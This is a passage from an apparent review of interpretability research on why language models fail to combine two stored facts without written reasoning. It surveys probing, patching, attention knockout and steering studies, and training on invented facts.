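The problem is most likely when researchers train a direction to maximize its effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared such directions with whole-state patches in *Whose Effect Is It?*. In one task, Qwen2.5-0.5B completed film reviews with words such as "great" or "terrible". A trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state did. Across their experiments, most of the excess effect disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of changing the input. Researchers dispute how far dormant pathways explain such cases, but comparing a partial patch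 with a whole-state patch is a simple safeguard.

A failed patch is also ambiguous, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong token or layer, or the information may exist in several places. Makelov and colleagues add that some components are normally inactive but take over when another part of the model changes.

### Cutting connections and adding directions

Attention knockout stops one token from receiving information directly from another. Researchers set the attention score between the two tokens to minus infinity in a chosen layer, which makes the weight of that connection zero. On the Imagine prompt, they could cut the connection from "is" back to "Imagine". If answers that were correct become wrong, the model needed that connection. If they stay correct, the information may have travelled through another layer or through a token in between.

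Steering adds a direction to the hidden state during a run:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Researchers often get v by subtracting the average hidden state for one kind of prompt from the average for another. If steering has the expected effect, the direction can influence the answer, but the model may not normally use it that way. A large change in almost any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers should also test random vectors of the same length as v.

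Sahoo and colleagues compared steering along the directions between their three types of reasoning with steering along 20 random directions. Their directions scored 40.0% on their measure of recovered accuracy, compared with an average of 31.7% for the random ones, but five of the random directions did at least as well (p = 0.286). They interpret this as a sign that the directions play no part in choosing a type of reasoning. But the result covers only one layer and one steering strength, and the model might use these directions in a way that this kind of steering doesn't imitate. The same caution applies to failed attempts to correct wrong answers by steering.

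A random direction can also be too weak a control. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer, which made three of them choose it 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the models used this hint when they explained their answers. In the strongest case, intervening on the direction that encoded the hint had more effect than intervening on a random direction. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on what the hint said. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the hint is "not established", because the model might use it in a way that the experiment didn't test.

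### Brackets as a test case

These methods are easier to judge on a task where we know exactly what a model needs to track. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny two-layer transformers on balanced brackets such as ([{}]). To predict the right closing bracket, a model has to track the most recently opened bracket that is still open, known as the top of the stack. It could also track depth, the number of open brackets, and the distance between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs. In the example, the depth after each bracket is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0.

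All three were decodable to some extent. A probe identified the top of the stack perfectly, while the correlation between the probes' estimates and the true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. Interventions gave very different results for the three:

- When Sharma and colleagues cut the attention connection to the top of the stack, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points. Cutting a random connection cost about 1 point.
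- Erasing the depth direction had no effect on harder versions of the task.
- Erasing eight directions that encode distance cost 1.5 points, while erasing eight random directions cost about 49 points.

They also used activation patching to find where the model retrieves the bracket. They changed an opening bracket so that the model made a mistake, then copied in states from the correct run at the position of the closing bracket. Copying a state from before the second layer's attention step fixed none of the mistakes, while copying one from after it fixed all of them.

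Probes can therefore decode depth and distance, but it is uncertain whether the model uses them, because a further test seems to conflict with the earlier one. Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, the lists of numbers that an attention step compares to set how much weight each token gets. Attention to the correct bracket, normally close to 1, fell by 0.78 to 0.89, so these directions may help the model find it. The earlier test could have missed this because it erased the directions from the last layer's hidden states, possibly after the attention step had already used them.

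The evidence from the queries and keys has a weakness too. Sharma and colleagues removed 8 to 32 directions in a model whose hidden states have only 64 numbers, and they did not report a comparison with removing random directions for this test.

They also trained four models on simple sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. In three of the models, cutting the second layer's connection from the subject to the verb reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth model passed on some of the information in the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they cut the connection in both layers. Cutting it in the second layer alone would have wrongly suggested that this model didn't need the connection.

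### Splitting a probe's direction into features

A probe's direction can mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features, which are recurring patterns drawn from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly small changes in each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one.

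Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the model's answer for 13% of the statements, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing sets of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. However, the probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's score. This suggests that some of what the probe detects influences the answer, but that a feature's alignment with the probe is a poor guide to whether it does.

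The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Removing features that appeared on both lists then flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features. Removing the shared features also did not make the model more honest. Among 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True".

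Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a sharper split for toxicity in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the features that fed only the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token on any prompt. Removing the features that drove only the next token changed that token every time and barely affected the probe. The split was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token on 25% of prompts. The toxicity result also applies only to the next token. A model may not need to recognise an insult to predict the word that follows it, but might need to recognise it to answer a later question about the text.

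### When a state matters but is hard to decode

Conversely, changing a model's internal state can change its answer even where probes perform poorly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, an image model with a similar layered design, to count shapes. In the middle layers, probes were poor at reading the total count from the tokens that covered an object. But when Huang and Chang copied one of these tokens from an image with two objects into the same position in an image with one, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. That position already contained an object, so they hadn't simply added another one. In the final layers, probes read the count from these tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying them no longer affected the answer.

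When the images had three or four objects, copying often moved the answer only part of the way to the right count. The middle-layer tokens may therefore contain partial information that the model combines later, and a probe trained on the total count isn't well suited to finding it.

A direction can also matter without being a good way to read the property that a probe tests. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports such a case in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both text and images. Intervening on one direction had a very strong effect, but that direction distinguished navigation problems from Boolean logic problems with only 54% accuracy. Random directions averaged 82.5%, and a probe on the whole hidden state scored 100%. The researchers would have missed this direction if they had used probe accuracy to choose which ones to test.

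### Matching results to the three failures

The table shows which failure best fits each pattern of results when a model gets the Imagine prompt wrong. It assumes that the probe has passed a control task and that the researchers have compared each intervention with suitable controls.

| Results | Best fit | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't name the performer of Imagine under any wording, and probes don't find Lennon on any prompt about the song | Not learned | The model has learned the link but can't recall it |
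| Probes find Lennon on "The performer of Imagine is" but not on the two-hop prompt, and copying the state across corrects the answer | Not formed | The two-hop prompt produces Lennon in a form that the probe misses |
| Probes find Lennon on the two-hop prompt, but replacing him with McCartney doesn't change the answer | Not used: the representation is inert | The model uses another copy of Lennon that the replacement didn't reach |
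| Probes find Lennon on the two-hop prompt, and replacing him changes the answer, but the original answer is still wrong | Not used: the representation affects the answer but not in the way needed | The model hasn't learned who Lennon's wife was |

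## Why do models that know two facts often fail to combine them?

The compositionality gap measures how often models fail to combine two facts they know, but not where in the network they fail. Since 2024, several teams have looked for where this happens in ordinary pretrained models answering two-hop questions without written reasoning. They agree that the bridge entity often appears in a model's hidden states even when the model then answers incorrectly, but they disagree about what happens after it appears.

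### Recalling the bridge entity and using it

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested three LLaMA 2 models on 45,595 prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The bridge entity in this example is the singer, Stevie Wonder. The researchers measured separately whether the models recalled the bridge entity and whether recalling it affected the answer.

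They measured recall by applying the logit lens to the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recording the log probability of the first token of Wonder's name. They then changed the song to "Thriller" and measured again. A model that carries out the first lookup should give Wonder's name a higher log probability with "Superstition" than with "Thriller". This happened in 71% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% for the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 50% by chance.

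For the second lookup, they compared the model's next-token probabilities on the two-hop prompt, p₂, with those on "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", p₁:

consistency = −½ [H(p₁, p₂) + H(p₂, p₁)]

H is the cross-entropy, which is high when one distribution gives little probability to tokens that are likely under the other. A higher consistency score therefore means the model responds to the two prompts more similarly. Yang and colleagues calculated whether a small change to the hidden state that strengthened recall of Wonder would also raise consistency. It did in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, again compared with 50% by chance.

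So larger models were better at recalling the bridge entity but no better at using it. The results varied a lot by question type. For prompts about the president of the country with a given national anthem, stronger recall of the country raised consistency in more than 80% of cases for all three models.

This fits "not used" better than the other two failures, but only loosely. Each percentage comes from the layer with the strongest effect, and the test didn't check whether the models knew the facts or answered correctly. The lack of improvement with size may also be specific to LLaMA 2. In their later test without shortcuts, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) found that larger models tended to combine known facts more often, though the benefit of size depended on the type of bridge entity.

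### Finding Lennon too late

Biran and colleagues compared questions that a model got right with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts. They used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which they could read each entity from the hidden states. They also looked for where information moved from the token "Imagine" to the final token, "is", where the model produces its answer. In one test, they cut attention between the two tokens, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the output changed.

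The table shows the average layer at which each step first appeared in LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers.

| Step | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge entity is readable at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information moves to the last token ("is") | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| The correct answer is readable at the last token | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When the model answers correctly, it typically identifies Lennon at "Imagine" before the information moves to "is". When it fails, the information tends to move before the model has identified Lennon, so it may not yet include him. If Lennon's identity reaches "is" in a later layer, few layers remain to look up his wife, and those layers may not store her name.

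The evidence for this order is less consistent in the other models. The bridge entity appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later on failed questions in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two. The attention test also counted a cut on correctly answered questions only if it made the answer wrong, while on failed questions it counted any cut that changed the text. This looser standard could make the transfer look earlier on failed questions than it was.

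Biran and colleagues tested the explanation more directly with back-patching, their method of moving a hidden state from a later layer to an earlier one. Moving the state at "Imagine" corrected 32% to 66% of failures, and moving the state at "is" corrected 36% to 62%.

A correction counted if any pair of layers produced it, and a model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, so some of the corrections could be luck. But luck doesn't easily explain which pairs worked. In LLaMA 2 13B, moving the state at "Imagine" into one of the last layers never helped. At "is", the most successful patches moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, which leaves the most layers for another lookup.

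The failures in which Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity are cases of "not used", because the model identified Lennon, but too late or in the wrong place to get from him to Ono.

Running out of layers can't easily explain every failure, though. In 33% to 65% of failures, Biran and colleagues could read the correct answer from the hidden state at the last token. Patchscopes may have completed some of these lookups itself. Where it didn't, the model had retrieved the correct answer but ranked another one higher.

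### When the bridge entity beats the answer

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found a likely competitor to the correct answer. They used a different wording, as in "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is his father, Leopold. A language model's hidden states depend only on the text so far, so those at "mother" are the same as in "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother is". The correct continuation of that shorter prompt is "Maria", and the upper layers at "mother" already favour that name. If the last token draws on those layers, the model also becomes more likely to answer "Maria".

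Yu and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on 568 questions in which all three entities were people. For each question, they compared the model's scores for the correct answer, the bridge entity and the answer to the question with the first relation left out (here Mozart's own wife, Constanze). The correct answer ranked highest in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity in 42.4% and the third candidate in 5.3%. When the correct answer did not rank highest, the bridge entity usually did. The models that answered "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country also gave the bridge entity instead of the answer.

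They then traced which tokens and layers raised each candidate's score. On failed questions, the last token took in more information from "mother", at around layer 28 of 32. The remaining layers raised Leopold's score, but they raised Maria's more. This partly supports Biran and colleagues, since the information arrives late. But the second lookup does begin, and these failures also count as "not used" because its result scores lower than the bridge entity.

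Yu and colleagues' remedy, back attention, adds a connection from higher layers to a lower one. On a second pass through the prompt, layer 6 can use the higher layers' hidden states from any token in the first pass. Training determines which states to bring back, whereas back-patching requires a researcher to choose the layers. On Biran and colleagues' questions, accuracy rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 8.8% to 40.1% in Mistral 7B.

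Those comparisons are with the models before any fine-tuning, so practice on similar questions may account for part of the gain. A smaller experiment avoids this problem by training three tiny models on the same sums of two or three numbers. A one-layer model reached 83.8%, a two-layer model 92.5%, and a one-layer model with back attention 93.8%. In this experiment, back attention, which sends information back through the same layer, helped about as much as adding a second layer.

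### Failures on one question and failures on all of them

A model that fails the Imagine prompt might still correctly complete "The spouse of the author of In His Own Write is", which also leads through Lennon to Ono. If so, it can look up Lennon's wife after identifying him indirectly, and something about the Imagine prompt prevents it from doing so. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to sort two models' failures on Biran and colleagues' questions into two groups. In both groups, the model knew the two facts separately. In one, it also correctly answered another two-hop question with the same bridge entity and second relation. In the other, it failed every such question in the dataset.

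The table shows how often they could read each piece of information in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Information | Right answer | Wrong here, right elsewhere | Wrong everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity at the end of the first hop | 63.1% | 75.2% | 48.7% |
| Bridge entity at the last token | 67.8% | 59.8% | 17.7% |
| Second relation at the last token | 66.9% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Correct answer at the last token | 56.5% | 22.7% | 18.3% |

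When the model failed only on some questions, the bridge entity usually reached the last token, but the correct answer seldom appeared there. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the bridge entity was readable at the last token more often on these questions than on those the model answered correctly (63.7% against 52.9%). Yao and colleagues suggest that the signal was too weak to trigger the second lookup.

When the model failed everywhere, the bridge entity was readable at the end of the first hop about half the time but rarely at the last token. When it did appear at the last token, it first appeared at layer 21 on average. The model seems to fail in these cases because the information doesn't reach the last token or reaches it too late.

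Yao and colleagues tested these explanations with two kinds of patch. Back-patching worked better on questions the model failed only in some contexts. On questions it failed in every context, copying the state from the end of the first hop directly to the last token usually worked better. This difference is good evidence that the two kinds of failure have different causes. The "weak signal" explanation is less certain, because the decoding rates measure how often an entity was readable, not how strongly the model represented it.

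When models fail to combine two facts only in some contexts, in most cases they have the abstraction but don't use it. Failures that occur in every context probably have mixed causes. Sometimes the model forms the bridge entity, which links the two facts, but doesn't pass it on to the next step, and sometimes it may never form it.

Another of their experiments shows that the bridge entity affects the answer once it reaches the last token. On a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, they replaced the representation of France with one of China, which should change the answer to the renminbi. Swaps like this had the expected effect 85% of the time for Llama and 97% for Qwen. Swapping the relation, for example from "currency" to "capital", worked only about 55% of the time.

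The same study used the diagnosis to improve knowledge editing, which changes a fact that a model has learned. It trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on each new fact and on small puzzles that used the fact, such as naming the capital of "the country colored in green" after reading that Japan was green. The model then answered 57.3% of multi-hop questions about the changed facts correctly, compared with 17.6% after editing with ROME, an older method that edits one early layer. Accuracy on the individual facts was nearly as high with ROME. The puzzles may have taught the model to combine facts in general, so the improvement doesn't confirm the diagnosis.

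### Does the model work hop by hop?

All three explanations assume the model finds Lennon first and then uses him to find Ono. *Layer-Order Inversion* questions this order for longer chains. It reports tests of GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on two- to four-hop questions that the models answered correctly. On two-hop questions, the order was as expected. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the question's subject, and the answer at layer 10.1, at the last token. On four-hop questions, the answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity did at layer 5.6.

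Biran and colleagues' two-hop results hint at something similar. In three of their six models, the answer became readable at the last token, on average, 1 to 5 layers before the bridge entity did. However, the averages cover different sets of questions, and the bridge entity had already appeared at the end of the first hop.

*Layer-Order Inversion* proposes that early layers recall many related entities at once, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. For example, "spouse" and "Imagine" together might lead the model to recall Yoko Ono before it identifies Lennon.

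An early trace of the answer may have little effect on the final output, though. In one test, the researchers copied states from a run with a distorted subject into the early layers of a normal run, at the last few tokens. In GPT-J, this reduced the probability of the right answer more than changing the states at the subject did. In Llama 3 8B, it had a much weaker effect than changing the states at the subject, so the stronger model seems to rely less on early traces of the answer.

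The paper attributes failures to weak recall and weak extraction. The evidence for weak recall is that when a model knew every fact but still failed, the entities needed for later hops were hard to read in the early layers. This is closest to "not formed", although what fails to form may be the answer or a later bridge entity rather than the first bridge entity. Weak extraction is a case of "not used", because the right answer is present in the later layers but doesn't stand out from the other entities.

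### Where the explanations make different predictions

Back-patching could work by giving the model more layers for the second lookup, by strengthening a weak signal or, as *Layer-Order Inversion* suggests, by restoring recall in the early layers, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right. Other interventions should distinguish between these explanations better.

One test is to strengthen the representation of Lennon in the last few layers. If that representation is too weak, this should make "Yoko Ono" more likely. If it competes with the representation of Ono, this should make "John Lennon" more likely. Yang and colleagues' results are compatible with both explanations, because in more than a third of cases, strengthening recall did not raise consistency, even at the best layer.

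Weakening the model's representation of Lennon in the last layers would also test the competition explanation. This should correct the answer if the model has already retrieved Ono. If the model identified Lennon too late to look up his wife, weakening him would not help, because Ono was never retrieved.

The wording should matter too. In "Imagine's performer's spouse is", the model processes "performer" before it has seen "spouse", so the upper layers at "performer" prepare to output "John Lennon". In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", both relations come before "Imagine". If competition is the problem, the model should answer "John Lennon" less often with the second wording. Yu and colleagues used the first wording and Biran and colleagues used the second, so each team may have found the main problem for the wording it used.

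### How far the gap has narrowed

All of these studies looked inside models with at most 70 billion weights, and mostly far fewer. For the leading closed models, the evidence comes from their answers. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested several generations of models on the same questions. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly, compared with 60% and 34% for Gemini 3 Pro. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

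Missing facts explain few of the remaining errors, at least for Claude Opus 4.5. It got 99.7% of the single facts right and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could write out its reasoning. Without written reasoning, it did worse than the older Opus 4.

Gemini's score is less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. To limit this, Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong. He estimates a bit under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the score. Both Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 date from late 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

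The best scores also depended on filler, the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, Gemini scored 46% on two-hop and 18% on three-hop questions. Filler gives the model more tokens at which to process the question in parallel, but it adds no facts or layers, so the longest chain of steps the model can carry out before answering stays the same. Pan and colleagues describe the number of layers as the main bottleneck for unwritten reasoning, but the gain from filler suggests that these models weren't making effective use of all their layers.

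In another of Greenblatt's comparisons, models were fairly good at recalling two numbers and adding them, but much worse at using the sum to look up another fact. Opus 4.5 could add two recalled numbers, such as an element's atomic number and a person's age at death, with 85.7% accuracy. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. We would expect this if results often become available too late for another lookup, though we can't tell from the scores where in the network that happens.

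Open models still have a large compositionality gap. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off, using only chains of facts that each model knew. The models answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly from memory, and no more than 12% of four-hop questions. The two-hop gap was therefore 36% to 63%, not much smaller than the gap Khandelwal and Pavlick found for Llama 3 on different questions.

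The same models got every two-hop question right when the facts were in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues replaced the real names with invented ones and mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations, so the models couldn't rely on memory or pick the only plausible name. These models can therefore use the result of one lookup in another, but they have difficulty doing so with facts stored in their weights. This is probably because a fact in the prompt is available to attention at every layer, while a stored fact may be retrievable only in some layers.

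Models sometimes fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. When the prompt described a random network of 50 to 60 points, the models could name a point exactly two links from a given one only 9% to 40% of the time. This is harder than following one chain because it requires following several branches and excluding the direct neighbours. But the smaller models in *Physics of Language Models* struggled even with a single two-step chain, and changing the wording or answer format didn't help.

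How a model learned the facts also seems to affect whether it can combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on invented facts recalled each one perfectly but combined them no better than chance.

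## What do models trained on known facts reveal about the cause?

When a pretrained model fails to combine two facts, researchers rarely know how it learned them. Its training text may have mentioned Lennon's marriage thousands of times, or put Lennon, Ono and "Imagine" in the same paragraph. Some researchers avoid this by inventing facts and training a model on them. They know which facts the model has seen, and whether it has had to use a given fact as one step of a two-hop question. They can also keep the answers to their test questions out of the training data, so the model can't have memorised them.

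### Practised and isolated facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, designed the experiment that most later studies build on. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and generated 20 random facts about each entity, 40,000 in total. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on all of these facts, along with two-hop questions built from 95% of them (practised facts). The other 5% (isolated facts) appeared in training only on their own.

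After about 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99% of its training examples right but no more than 9.2% of new two-hop questions about practised facts. Accuracy on the new questions approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. On questions that combined two isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues found that the lower layers look up the first fact and the upper layers look up the second. A fact used in both steps must therefore be stored in both places, but training doesn't push the model to store an isolated fact in the upper layers. The same kind of model could compare isolated facts, such as two people's ages, because it can look up both in parallel in the lower layers. So its difficulty was looking up one fact after another, not using two facts at once.

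### The second fact is the one that matters

In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) added questions that mix a practised fact with an isolated one. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same four test sets and tried to explain the results. They trained an eight-layer model for 3.5 million steps on 38,000 practised facts, 2,000 isolated facts and 273,600 two-hop questions. The table shows its accuracy on new questions, next to that of a redesigned "looped" model discussed below.

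| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | About 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Almost 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost 0% | 84% |

The standard model could start from a fact that it had never combined with anything, but it couldn't finish with one.

Ye and colleagues ruled out the possibility that isolated facts are simply less familiar. They took some practised facts and removed every training question that used them as the second step, but kept the questions that used them as the first. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts as the second step, while its accuracy on other questions didn't change. So the model has to be trained on each fact as the second step, because training on it as the first step doesn't carry over.

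### Testing for an abstraction of the bridge entity

The model might still fail because it has no general representation of the bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues tested this by swapping hidden states between contexts. In the running example, a two-hop question might describe Lennon as "the performer of Imagine", while a single fact describes him as "the author of In His Own Write". They copied the layer-5 state that should represent Lennon from the single fact into the two-hop question. They also replaced the state at the second relation, "spouse", with one from a question that had a different answer, in case the model had already stored "Yoko Ono" there. If the model still answers "Yoko Ono", the two descriptions must have produced interchangeable representations of Lennon.

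Early in training, these swaps rarely worked. Their success rate then rose along with accuracy on new questions about practised facts. Swaps that took the state from an isolated fact began to work later, at about the time the model learned to answer questions that start with one. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the state with random noise, accuracy dropped, so the model relies on that state.

By the end of training, then, the model had an abstraction of the bridge entity and could use it on questions with a practised second fact. When the first fact was practised and the second was isolated, the model formed the bridge entity in the same way, so the failure must have come afterwards.

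Decoding alone would have misled researchers about when this abstraction appeared. Ye and colleagues could read the bridge entity with the logit lens in 92.1% of cases while the model was still only memorising its training examples. But at that stage, copying the state into another two-hop question almost never produced the answer that follows from the copied entity.

### What the upper layers learned instead

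Zhang and colleagues proposed that training on single facts prepares the upper layers for a different task from the one multi-step questions require. When a model learns "The spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono", the lower layers already produce a representation of Ono by layer 5, so the layers above only have to turn it into an output token. On the Imagine question, layer 5 represents Lennon instead, and the layers above have to look up his wife.

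They first tested this by checking how well a single matrix W could replace the upper layers:

h_final ≈ W h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state at the relation's token in layer ℓ, and h_final is the state at the same token in the last layer. They fitted W on some examples and tested it on others. For single facts, the fit was nearly perfect from layer 5 onwards, as expected if the upper layers only convert a finished answer into the output format. For two-hop questions, the fit at layer 5 was much worse, because the second relation's token still needed information from elsewhere in the question.

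The fit describes what the upper layers do but doesn't show what they depend on, so Zhang and colleagues also cut attention connections, three layers at a time. For single facts, cutting the connection from the relation back to the subject had most of its effect in the lower layers and only a minor effect in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, cutting the connection from the second relation back to the first, where the bridge entity forms, had almost no effect in the lower layers but reduced accuracy to nearly zero in layers 6 to 8. The upper layers therefore do a lookup on two-hop questions that they don't have to do on single facts.

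### Two repairs

If this diagnosis is right, giving the upper layers the missing practice should help. Zhang and colleagues collected layer-5 states for entities and relations from practised two-hop questions. They fed pairs of these states into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the answers to the isolated facts. In the running example, the upper layers would receive the states for "Lennon" and "spouse" and be trained to answer "Yoko Ono". They alternated this with ordinary training so that the model would keep its existing abilities.

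Accuracy rose substantially on both test sets where the standard model had failed, even though the training never included a two-hop question about an isolated fact. The extra training took 7,750 steps, compared with 3.5 million for the original model. So little training probably would not have helped if the model had no representations of the entities.

The second repair was the looped architecture, which uses the same weights for the bottom four layers and the top four. The model processes the question, then passes the resulting hidden states through the same layers again, so what it learns about looking up a fact in the first pass is also available in the second.

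Looping also made the model's internal state for the bridge entity more like its state for an entity named in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge entity's layer-5 state in a two-hop question with the same entity's layer-1 state when the prompt names it. The cosine similarity of the two states (1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated) was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one.

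The looped results in the table may be optimistic for a model of this size. Elsewhere in the study, Zhang and colleagues reported that the model with shared weights scored 80% when only the first fact was isolated and 60% when both were. Depth may explain part of the difference, since looped models with more layers did better and one with four layers scored only about 10% with two isolated facts. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) also found that models that reuse layers can combine facts where standard ones struggle. Running more loops let their models follow longer chains than they were trained on, but too many loops made the answers worse.

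This kind of generalisation doesn't require long training. *Is Grokking Worthwhile? (2026)* found that a model with shared weights transferred to new facts as well without grokking as with it, provided its training data contained enough single facts and combinations.

### Right place, wrong form

Both repairs are consistent with two explanations. The upper layers may fail because they don't store the isolated facts, as Wang and colleagues argued, or because they can't use the bridge entity in the form the lower layers produce. Training the upper layers on isolated facts in hidden-state form would fix either problem, and so would looping.

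In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a looped model that recalled every individual fact perfectly in one pass, so missing facts could not explain its errors. It still correctly answered only 71.1% of new questions about practised facts and 8.3% of questions about isolated ones. After the first pass, the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both cases. But the hidden state wasn't very similar to the entity's embedding, the list of numbers the model starts from when the entity's name is in the text. The cosine similarity was 0.33 for practised facts and 0.27 for isolated ones.

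Fu and colleagues then mixed some of the embedding into the hidden state between the two passes:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αe

Here h is the hidden state where the bridge entity forms, e is the rescaled embedding of the entity that the logit lens ranks highest, and α sets how much of e to mix in. Accuracy on isolated facts rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α = 0.1 and approached 100% with α at about 0.5. This required no retraining and no new information, since e came from the model's own state.

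This is the clearest evidence that a model can represent an entity in a form that its next step can't use. The model had formed the bridge entity and stored the second fact, but it had not learned to use its own output as the subject of another lookup. In terms of the three failures, the model did not use the bridge entity because it lacked the operation needed to do so.

Looping worked much better for Zhang and colleagues than for Fu and colleagues. A likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues used the same entities in their practised and isolated facts, so nearly every entity had served as a bridge in some training question. Fu and colleagues used separate entities for the isolated facts, and these had never served as bridges. Their training data also contained fewer two-hop questions for each fact.

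### Teaching a model that b is b

A simpler remedy is to train the model to repeat the bridge entity. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained models only on single facts, with no two-hop questions. They then added examples in which an entity b was both the input and the correct output. They call these examples an identity bridge because they link the entity as an output to the same entity as an input.

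To check the connection, Lin and colleagues took the hidden state from a first fact, such as "the performer of Imagine", and inserted it in place of "John Lennon" in the second fact. The model never produced the right answer for facts it had not combined before unless it had the identity bridge, in which case it often succeeded. When they included the extra examples for only some of the bridge entities, two-hop accuracy closely matched the proportion of entities included.

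The improvement in accuracy doesn't mean that the model had learned to reason in two steps. Lin and colleagues found the same effect in a model too simple to do so, which gives each possible answer y a score by adding up one number for each token in the question:

score(y) = W[Imagine, y] + W[performer, y] + W[spouse, y]

Training on "Lennon → Lennon" and on Lennon's marriage gives Lennon's row of the table W high scores for both "Lennon" and "Ono". Training on the link between Imagine and Lennon gives Imagine's row a high score for "Lennon". The training procedure favours simple tables in which similar rows share structure, so Imagine's row also gets a higher score for "Ono". The relation words then only have to shift the choice from bridge entities towards final answers, and the model can output "Ono" without identifying Lennon first.

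Lin and colleagues proved that this shortcut works in the simplest case, with one first relation. As they raised the number of first relations from one to nine, GPT-2's accuracy fell along with the simple model's, which suggests that GPT-2 relied on a similar shortcut. Starting from smaller weights or penalising large ones restored much of the lost accuracy. It also brought the hidden state after the first fact closer to that of the bridge entity, so those models may have been closer to genuine two-step reasoning.

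Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, adapted the identity bridge to a harder task, in which any of 20 relations could appear in either step, but two-hop accuracy stayed at zero. When they instead put a meaningless placeholder before each single fact in the training data, a standard transformer learned to combine isolated facts perfectly. The placeholder moved each fact into the position that the second step occupies in a two-hop question.

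This worked only if practised facts also appeared in the new format and the training data still contained two-hop questions. When only the isolated facts had the placeholder, the model couldn't combine them. Besides practice in the right position, it needed examples that connected the new format to the lookup it had already learned. The full result comes from a small set of 200 entities, and with 2,000, accuracy was still incomplete when training stopped.

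### Invented facts in ordinary English

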